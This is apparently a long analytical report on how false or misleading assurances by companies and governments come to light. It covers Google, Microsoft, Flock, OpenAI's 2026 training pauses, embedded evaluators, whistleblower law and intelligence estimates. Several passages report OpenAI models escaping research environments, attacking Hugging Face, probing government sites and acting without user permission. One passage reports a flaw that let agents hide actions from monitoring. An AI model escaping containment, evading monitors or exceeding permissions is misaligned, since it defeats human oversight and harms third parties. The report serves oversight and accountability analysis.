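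On 11 December Pichai told a congressional committee that Google had "no plans to launch a search service in China". He admitted that "over 100 people" had worked on Dragonfly at one point, while sources on the project put the number closer to 300, according to The Intercept (2018). His statement about plans may have been true by then. Members of Google's privacy team had complained that the project's leaders had not told them it was using real search queries from China. The company had shut down the system that analysed those queries and moved several groups of engineers to other work, according to *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018).

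Some employees remained suspicious, and in March 2019 they reported about 900 changes to Dragonfly's code since December. Google called this "wholly inaccurate speculation" (TechSpot, 2019). The changes were weak evidence of a secret revival, because engineers also edit code when they dismantle a project or reuse parts of it. That July, another Google executive, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019). This was much clearer than "no plans", because a single engineer still assigned to the project could have refuted it.

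Dragonfly was also under way when Google published its AI principles in June 2018. At the December hearing, Representative David Cicilline told Pichai that the project seemed "completely inconsistent" with the principles' exclusion of technologies that contravene human rights. Google might have disputed that reading, but in June nobody outside the small group working on Dragonfly could have raised the question.

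### Microsoft's "no evidence"

Microsoft sells cloud storage, AI translation and other services to Israel's Ministry of Defence. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to compile phone calls and text messages gathered through mass surveillance. The Associated Press article *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* reports that internal Microsoft data linked several Azure accounts to Unit 8200, the Israeli counterpart of the NSA.

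After employees protested, Microsoft conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. Reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI "to target or harm people" in Gaza, and no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) noted that the statement was unsigned.

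Microsoft disclosed that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or see into the cloud services that other companies ran for the Israeli government. A reader might reasonably have assumed that Microsoft could check everything else, including Azure.

On 6 August the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200 kept a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* is based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. The unit had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. With Azure it could store the calls of millions of people, and its staff spoke of "a million calls an hour".

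The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, while several sources said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

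Microsoft said it had never known about the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military went further, saying that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. That was hard to believe, since Microsoft had publicly said in May that it sold cloud services to the ministry. According to The Guardian's *Microsoft investigates Israeli military’s use of Azure cloud storage* (2025), the military's denial surprised Microsoft's leaders.

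Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's accounts. He did not say that the company had confirmed the use of the archive in airstrikes.

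Microsoft enforced its terms by disabling the accounts, but this probably did not end the surveillance. Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

### Why the first review missed the archive

Part of the explanation is that Microsoft, to protect its customers' privacy, does not read their content in such investigations, so its reviewers could not open the files and listen to the calls. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian* had sources outside Microsoft with information "we could not access".

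But the second review followed the same rule. It used only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal documents, and still found signs of the archive. At least some of those records must have existed in May, because Unit 8200 had been working with Microsoft's engineers since 2021. The August reviewers had a precise allegation, which named a unit, a type of data and a country. The earlier reviewers had less information, though the Associated Press had already connected Unit 8200 with Azure and mass surveillance.

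The first review also relied partly on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel, according to The Guardian. Some of the employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. After the August report, executives at headquarters doubted that these employees had told them everything, and wondered whether some felt more loyal to the military than to the company. The reliability of Microsoft's public statement therefore depended on what its own employees had been willing to disclose.

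The reviewers may also have asked too narrow a question. Microsoft's main finding in May concerned targeting and harm, and a finding of no evidence that its servers had helped to kill anyone could have been true even if they stored millions of intercepted calls. Its second finding, that the ministry had not broken the terms of service, should have covered the stored calls, because Microsoft later said those terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

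A review with these weaknesses was likely to find nothing whether or not the archive existed, so its result should have changed an outsider's estimate only slightly. Microsoft's statement that "We found no evidence" may have been honest, but it would have been more informative if the company had added that nobody had looked at the contents of Azure and that the people it had asked managed the contract.

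Globes reported that the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 after an investigation into whether local managers had been open with headquarters. Several managers in the branch's governance department had also left. Microsoft declined to comment on the report.

On 4 June, Microsoft announced the end of its inquiry, according to *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). The inquiry's findings had not changed since September. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* pointed out that nobody had examined the contents of the Israeli military's data, and that Microsoft did not mention the departures.

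Microsoft promised, in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, to make closer checks before it signs national security contracts and to review how it oversees employees who hold foreign security clearances. It had already opened a channel for staff to report concerns anonymously. These measures could help headquarters learn what a local office knows, but they do not let Microsoft see what customers store. An employee with a foreign clearance who knows what is stored may still be legally barred from reporting it, much as Senator Wyden could not reveal the NSA's telephone-records programme.

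### Flock Safety and federal agencies

Flock Safety, an American company, makes roadside cameras that read number plates, and its system lets police forces search one another's records. In 2025 many people wanted to know whether federal immigration agents were using the system. Flock said it had no contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, and that local police decided who could see their data.

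On 25 August Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged that the company had run limited pilot programmes with two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations (a branch of ICE). He said the pilots were meant to combat human trafficking and fentanyl, and that Flock had now paused them. He conceded that the company had communicated poorly. The same day, the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, said his office had found that Customs and Border Protection had gained access to Illinois camera data, despite a state law restricting its use for immigration enforcement.

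Langley said that Flock had no contract with the department. His denial could be true, since a pilot may run without a contract, but it was misleading because people had asked about contracts to find out about access.

Federal agents also had less formal access to the system. In May the news site 404 Media had reported that local officers were running searches for immigration authorities. Refusing accounts to every federal agency would not have prevented this. The evidence came from Flock's search logs, which researchers had obtained from an Illinois police department through a public-records request. The logs record the reason an officer enters for each search, but an officer can enter a vague or false one, so they will not reveal every such search. Even so, they allowed outsiders to test a company's assurance without a leak, which was not possible with Dragonfly or the Azure archive.

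### Early statements by OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have also given assurances about their own models. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked about an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time". No public evidence shows that this was false. But he added that OpenAI was doing other work on top of GPT-4, so he was not describing a pause in AI development. That November he told the *Financial Times* that the company was working on GPT-5, so his April statement was out of date by then, even if it had been true when he made it.

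In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules for customers. It kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people, and said the change would allow national security work such as cybersecurity. Like Google's change a year later, this withdrew a commitment but did not show that the commitment had been false. Still, anyone relying on the old rule had to keep checking whether it applied.

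The dispute about Anthropic is over whether the company made a promise at all. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and reported that the largest version outperformed GPT-4 on several standard tests. Critics objected that Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Some relied on people's recollections of private conversations with its leaders. In public, Anthropic had written in 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, but it gave this as a reason for not publishing some of its research. That is much weaker than a promise never to release the most capable model.

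Investors or employees may have sincerely believed that Anthropic promised more. Without a record of what the company said, an outsider cannot tell whether it broke a promise, changed a stated intention, or never said what they remember.

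## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026 and who could check them

In 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, a claim about a single model. OpenAI made two broader announcements in August and September 2026, saying it had stopped training some of its most capable models while it improved its safeguards. No public evidence shows that either announcement was false, but the public had little more than OpenAI's word for them. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and did not tell the public for three weeks.

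The pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's models got out of closed research environments, attacking the AI company Hugging Face in July and gaining limited internet access in September.

### What stopped in the summer

OpenAI described the first pause on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had taken several measures, which lasted for different lengths of time:

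- Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let this work resume case by case.
- For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well, on its "latest models intended for deployment".
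- It put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold and gave no date for starting it.
- It kept many experiments with an unreleased model called Astra on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

Meanwhile OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, along with any Astra work that met the new security requirements. It said only that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Some news reports made the pause sound more complete. Shepparton News, for example, reported that the company had paused training on Astra, although OpenAI's statement said some of it was continuing.

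The dates of the two-week pause were also unclear. OpenAI did not say when it began, and according to Shepparton News the company did not answer when asked. OpenAI's statement described the pause in the past tense, but ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the same day that the company "would pause" training. A reader of both could not tell whether the pause was over or about to start.

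OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face incident when it paused, but it was also at least partly keeping an earlier promise. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development at the "critical" level of hacking ability until it had worked out further safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level. Anthropic weakened a similar commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

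The pause did not keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI began releasing it in early September with a "critical" rating for cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). 刘 (2026), writing for a Chinese business news site, reported that Altman had said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones.

Anthropic's position also changed that summer. In mid-August, it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 2 September, it had disclosed its own training pause (Fortune, 2026). These statements do not necessarily conflict, since a company can pause without believing it has to.

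### The September pause and its unannounced end

On Friday 25 September OpenAI announced a wider stop. It suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026). Micah Carroll, a manager at OpenAI, went slightly further, writing on X that all inference (running trained models) with these models had stopped. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that the pause did not affect the public versions of ChatGPT or the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models.

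OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It set no date and, in that statement, named nobody outside the company who would decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, six days after the announcement. It disclosed this on 23 October, saying it had tightened security and barred its frontier models from the internet during training (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Reinforcement learning and internal use of the models had both restarted (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). Neither report mentions whether the very large run that OpenAI had put on hold in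 August also resumed.

For those 22 days, anyone relying on OpenAI's latest announcement would have thought training was still suspended. OpenAI had not lied, because it had never promised to announce the restart. But its assurance was out of date in less than a week, and outsiders had no way of knowing.

Even the length of the pause is uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counted 11 days, which would mean the pause began on 20 September, the date of the incident. The pause lasted six days if counted from the announcement. KSL dated the incident to 2 September, but other reports give 20 September. OpenAI may have stopped some work before announcing the pause, but these reports do not establish that.

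### The model released during the pause

OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, during the September pause, on 29 September. This was four days after the announcement and two days before training resumed. That day's headlines could have confused readers, because *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn a release, while *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) covered a launch.

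They were writing about different models. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, or how well a model keeps to what people want. It also tended to continue tasks without asking the user's permission, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026). OpenAI went ahead with Sol, a cheaper model.

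The release did not break the terms of the pause, which covered work inside OpenAI and not the sale of finished models. But it shows how much depended on the phrase "most capable models". Le Recul reported that OpenAI had given Sol its highest rating for cybersecurity risk, and Wheatley's headline compared its performance to Astra's. If Sol was one of the "most capable models", OpenAI must have finished evaluating it before 25 September. If it was not, the phrase left out a model to which OpenAI had given its top risk rating. Either way, someone who read "OpenAI pauses training" as a promise that no powerful new model would appear that week would have been wrong.

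### What an outsider could have confirmed

In late September, outsiders could confirm some of the events around the pause. Hugging Face had disclosed the July attack, so the public did not have to rely on OpenAI for that. Anyone could see that ChatGPT still worked and that Sol was on sale. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. Outsiders can sometimes find out what a company's models do to other people's computers, but it is much harder for them to see what the company is doing on its own computers.

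It was difficult to check whether the training had stopped. Release dates could not show this, because a model may be released weeks or months after most of its training. Even metering a data centre's power supply might not have been enough, because OpenAI was still serving customers and the pause did not cover its less capable models.

Commenters quoted by 刘 in August had already complained that OpenAI's safety work was close to a black box. One wondered whether AI companies might use safety pauses to explain away training runs that were going badly. An outsider could hardly have told whether a pause was for safety or because of a bad run. Both could be true at once, since a company gives up little by pausing a disappointing run.

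During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers then released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. This is good evidence that OpenAI was testing its defences, but it is little evidence of whether the training had stopped.

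OpenAI also disclosed facts that made it look bad. In August, it had said that staff were expected to pause an activity if its new monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert and they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. In the September incident, monitoring detected the problem in under 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, and OpenAI acknowledged that its automatic shut-off had failed (Radar Digital). If the problem raised a highest-priority alert, the procedure did not work as OpenAI had described it five weeks earlier.

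A company inventing a pause for publicity would have had little reason to volunteer this. It would also have had to trust many employees to keep quiet about training that had never stopped. OpenAI probably did pause the work it described, but it is far less clear whether this slowed the company much. OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but outsiders cannot check that claim either.

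### The September calls for a slower pace

Between the two pauses, leaders of four rival companies said AI development should slow down. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026) recorded the responses in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer of the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in the evening that the essay pointed in the right direction.

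None of them said that his company had already slowed down. Amodei proposed that the leading companies, with help from democratic governments, agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He thought democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. A company could sincerely have endorsed this plan while still developing AI at full speed and waiting for the others.

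Critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their favour. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported the objection that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could freeze their lead in place. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at a valuation of about $2 trillion. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere but said his proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

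OpenAI partly met Sacks's challenge 13 days later, when it paused without any agreement from its rivals. Altman had also said that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI gave up more in these two decisions than it would have by expressing support, though pausing training for six days is a small sacrifice. A company may announce a pause for selfish reasons and still carry it out, so the critics' suspicions are a better reason to demand evidence of a pause than to assume it is fake.

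On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI could exceed human abilities, and prove they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin noted that they did not say who would check.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's essay suggested that companies allow checks by giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. An outside assessor with continuing access inside an AI company is called an embedded evaluator.

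The two companies have since made arrangements on different terms:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like an employee's; other evaluators get less | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions; other evaluators have more limited rights to publish | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

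Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI set out its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Both have daily access, but bank examiners work for the government and have legal authority, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

An embedded evaluator could have answered some of the questions that outsiders could not in September, such as whether the training had stopped and on what date it started again. The evaluator would have needed to see which jobs were running on OpenAI's computers, and the agreed scope might not have included those records. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could also matter a great deal, because a report that training has resumed is much less useful if it comes three weeks late.

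An earlier pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows both the value of access and its limits. In 2026 they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. But METR and Redwood said on 22 October that they had not verified the fixes, so the public again had to rely on OpenAI's account.

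Evaluators can also struggle to understand the records they are allowed to see. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records after the Hugging Face attack were "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He also said that companies sometimes run models internally without the safeguards that protect public versions. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged doing this in tests that led to hacking incidents. An evaluator who examined only the public version of a model would not see how it behaves without those safeguards.

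### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best example so far of what access to a company's internal data can add. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used this access to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving. It found that they were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

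METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said that it understated this acceleration. A member of the public reading the report would have had little chance of noticing the understatement, because the speed of a company's research depends on unreleased models and internal experiments, and outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish or sell.

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress set in its own safety policy. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the decision, but does not prove it. A statement in such a filing is stronger evidence than a blog post, because investors can sue over material falsehoods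 in it.

The assessment came less than two months after Amodei called for a slower pace. He had proposed a joint slowdown, and the companies had not agreed on one, so the assessment does not show that Anthropic broke a promise. But anyone who took his essay to mean that Anthropic's own research was slowing would have been badly mistaken.

The public could not fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The redaction may be justified, since publishing the evidence would work against the purpose of the assessment if it shows how to make AI research faster. But readers have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic.

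Olson reported that sceptics of METR point to its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. He also wrote that many AI safety organisations employ former staff of the leading laboratories and accept free use of their models. These ties could make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass a company, or lead both to make the same assumptions. In this case METR publicly contradicted its host, Anthropic, on an important question, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were protecting the company. A favourable finding from METR would be harder to interpret, and would be more convincing if a second evaluator with the same access but no such ties agreed.

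### Auditors due by the end of December

The US government is also promoting outside checks. On 29 September, during OpenAI's second pause, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

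This would extend outside checking to companies that have not announced embedded evaluators on the scale of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. But the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until those standards exist, it is hard to know what passing an audit would mean. An auditor might confirm that a company has a procedure for pausing dangerous training without checking whether a particular pause took place.

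The companies will also choose who checks them. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but under professional rules and legal penalties that developed over many decades. The accord is voluntary, and a company that dislikes an auditor's questions may be able to find another.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators and auditors learn much from talking to staff. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Training had resumed eight days earlier, but the public did not learn this until two weeks after the announcement. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts of the firings in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

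OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust", and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

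The public evidence does not show who is right. Even a company that works with outside evaluators has secrets to protect, such as the details of unreleased models, and an employee could mishandle them while doing legitimate safety work. But a breach of information rules could also be a pretext for getting rid of critics. To decide between these accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules said, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same.

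An employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute about contact with METR has a reason to say less to METR, even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. This weakens one of the better reasons for believing the company's announcements. Employees' silence about a supposed pause is some evidence that it is real if they feel free to object, but much weaker evidence if they are afraid to.

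OpenAI could reduce this problem by telling staff in writing what they may share with evaluators without asking permission. Such a rule became more important in November, when METR became one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law written for people who report dangers at AI companies. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses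 it.

The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models or how they manage them, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A false claim to have paused training because a model was dangerous would probably violate this rule. An employee who knew the truth could report it to the state attorney general, who can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. That penalty is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the publicity might do it more harm.

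SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. An engineer who runs the training computers would be among the first to know that a pause was false, but might not be protected. Other laws may help in some cases. For example, federal law protects people who report securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and lying to investors about a pause could count as securities fraud.

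SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The law covers reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem, but it does not list journalists or outside evaluators. Whether it could help the three researchers OpenAI dismissed would depend on what they reported and to whom. Their contact with METR would not be enough by itself.

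OpenAI has called for changes to SB 53 that would require companies to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would give investigators more records to examine but would not extend the protection for employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, proposed covering contractors as well as employees. The EU's AI Act provides for the EU's general whistleblower rules to cover people who report breaches of the Act. Since November 2025, they have been able to send anonymous reports to the European Commission's AI Office.

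## How often assurances were false, and how the truth came out

Insiders exposed more of the false assurances in the preceding cases than any other source did, so it matters whether staff at AI companies can safely talk to outsiders. The table compares those cases, leaving out promises about future conduct, such as Google's pledge on weapons. The times run from the statement until good evidence of the truth reached a foreign government or the public. For Iran's reporting, the time is counted from its secret import of uranium in 1991.

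| Speaker and date | Claim | Truth | Time until the truth came out | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1969–70 | Germ and toxin weapons given up | True of the programme, but the CIA kept some toxin | 5 years | Senate inquiry |
| Soviet Union, 1975 | No biological weapons | False | 14 years | Insider (defector) |
| South Africa, 1977 | No intention to make nuclear explosives | False | 16 years | Government's own admission |
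| Iraq, 1991–95 | No offensive biological programme | False | 4 years | Inspectors, using purchase records |
| Iran, until 2002 | All required nuclear activity reported | False | About 12 years | Exile group, then inspectors |
| South Africa, 1993 | All nuclear bombs dismantled | True, as far as inspectors could tell | 6 months | Inspectors, using plant records |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | No chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | True | About 2 years | Inspectors, after an invasion |
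| US intelligence director, 2013 | No data "wittingly" collected on millions of Americans | False | 12 weeks | Insider, through journalists |
| He Jiankui, 2017 | Making gene-edited people now would be irresponsible | Misleading, as he was about to try | 22 months | Journalist, using a public register |
| Syria, 2017 | No chemical weapons | False | 9 years | Inspectors, after a change of government |
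| Google, 2018 | Only "some exploration" of a Chinese search engine | False | Weeks | Insider, through journalists |
| US health officials, 2021 | No gain-of-function funding in Wuhan | Depends on the definition | 5 months | Grant records |
| Microsoft, 2025 | No evidence that Israel's defence ministry broke its terms | Wrong, perhaps honestly | 3 months | Insiders, through journalists |
| Flock Safety, 2025 | No contract with federal immigration agencies | Misleading | Months | State officials and the company itself |
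| Iran, 2025 | Nuclear programme entirely peaceful | Unresolved | – | – |
| Pentagon, 2026 | No interest in AI mass surveillance of Americans | Unresolved | – | – |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most capable models suspended | Probably true, but out of date in 6 days | 22 days after the restart | Company's own announcement |

Ten of these seventeen assurances were false or misleading, and four were true or nearly so. These well-documented cases are not a random sample, so they do not show that most assurances are false. The table is better evidence of how the truth comes out.

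The five false assurances about weapons went unexposed for between four and sixteen years, while the other five were all exposed within two. In three of those five, insiders went to journalists, which was hardly possible in Moscow or Baghdad. But the gap is smaller than it looks. Clapper's answer was exposed after only twelve weeks, but by then the NSA had been secretly collecting telephone records for almost twelve years. The company cases are also recent. If a company gave a false assurance in 2018 and kept the secret as long as South Africa did, nobody would find out until 2034.

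Inspectors did best where a government could no longer keep them out or no longer wanted to. Iraq had lost a war, South Africa had decided to disclose its programme, and Syria's old government had fallen. A satellite picture gave the first warning of South Africa's test site, but satellite pictures did not settle any of these cases.

The Soviet, Iraqi and Syrian governments denied everything. American officials and companies more often relied on narrow meanings of words such as "collect", "exploration" and "contract", perhaps because they expected to have to defend their statements later to lawmakers, courts or reporters.

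The true assurances took the most effort to confirm. South Africa had to open its plants and records, and Iraq's assurances were confirmed only after an invasion.

### Biological weapons programmes over a century

Researchers can reduce the bias towards famous lies by listing every country that may have had a programme. On the published evidence, 23 states had, probably had or possibly had a biological weapons programme at some time in the past century. The number of active programmes rose from none in 1920 to possibly as many as eight in 1990. Most were small and unsophisticated, and many were short-lived.

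The words "probably" and "possibly" are important because even intelligence agencies find it hard to learn about these programmes, and governments have made accusations that they later softened. In 2004, for example, the United States scaled back its claims about Cuba after a stricter study. Accusations also get repeated, so five lists naming the same country may all rest on one piece of evidence, and a researcher has to trace each accusation to its origin to find out. In 1991 a newspaper reported in a headline that eleven countries were defying the ban on germ weapons, more than the highest estimate of active programmes for 1990.

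Not all of the 23 states lied. No worldwide treaty prohibited countries from developing germ weapons until the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and the United States had a programme for decades before Nixon ended it. To calculate a rate of false assurances from the list, a researcher would need to know which of these governments denied having a programme while they had one, and how many governments truthfully denied having one.

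### American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes

For nuclear weapons, we can instead count how often intelligence estimates of foreign programmes were too high or too low, because the United States has declassified many of its past estimates. An overestimate often means that the agency disbelieved a denial that was at least partly true, while an underestimate may mean that it accepted a false one.

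The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount compared American estimates of nuclear weapons programs with what later became known about them. An early version of their study, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered 16 of the 25 states that scholars think tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found many more overestimates than underestimates or correct estimates, and attributed this mainly to the influence of existing policy on analysts. By 2010 Montgomery counted nine overestimates among the 16 countries, according to *Weapons grade*, Koch's profile in a university magazine.

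Such counts can change as evidence emerges. Montgomery's nine included North Korea, and Koch reported his view that American warnings in the early 2000s about a secret uranium enrichment programme now seemed dubious. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scholars a hall of centrifuges that it said were enriching uranium. This made the earlier warnings look much less like a simple overestimate, though it did not prove them right about the programme's size or timing.

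American agencies also wrote worldwide forecasts of which countries would seek the bomb, usually over the next ten years. Twelve of these, from 1957 to 1991, are now public. Eight strongly overestimated the number of countries that would pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, three slightly underestimated it, and in one the errors cancelled out. This tally includes firm predictions, such as that a country "will" build a bomb, but not statements that it "might".

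In 1985 the US National Intelligence Council, which approves such forecasts, examined why recent ones had been so far off. Analysts could see a country's reactors and laboratories but often knew little about what its leaders wanted, so they assumed that technical progress would continue steadily until the country had a bomb. The tally is the same after allowing for the possibility that the warnings stopped some countries by prompting the United States to put pressure on them.

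Two other researchers rate the agencies more highly. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, tested nearly 200 judgments about countries' intentions from the forecasts of 1957 to 1966 and found that close to 80 per cent were correct. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* gives separate figures for the judgments most like an assurance, predictions that a country would not pursue the bomb. The percentages work out at 7 correct out of 11 in 1957 and 1958, and 92 out of 105 from 1960 to 1966.

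The second figure is encouraging, but the 105 tests behind it are not independent, because analysts judged the same countries repeatedly. West Germany and Japan account for 20 judgments each in the full set. Miller also left out 54 judgments that were too vague to test. When he used another scholar's list of which countries had pursued the bomb, the overall success rate fell to about 75 per cent.

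Alex Bollfrass reported on Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, that British and American estimates of nuclear programmes during the Cold War were right well over 90 per cent of the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, which seems to contradict Montgomery and Mount.
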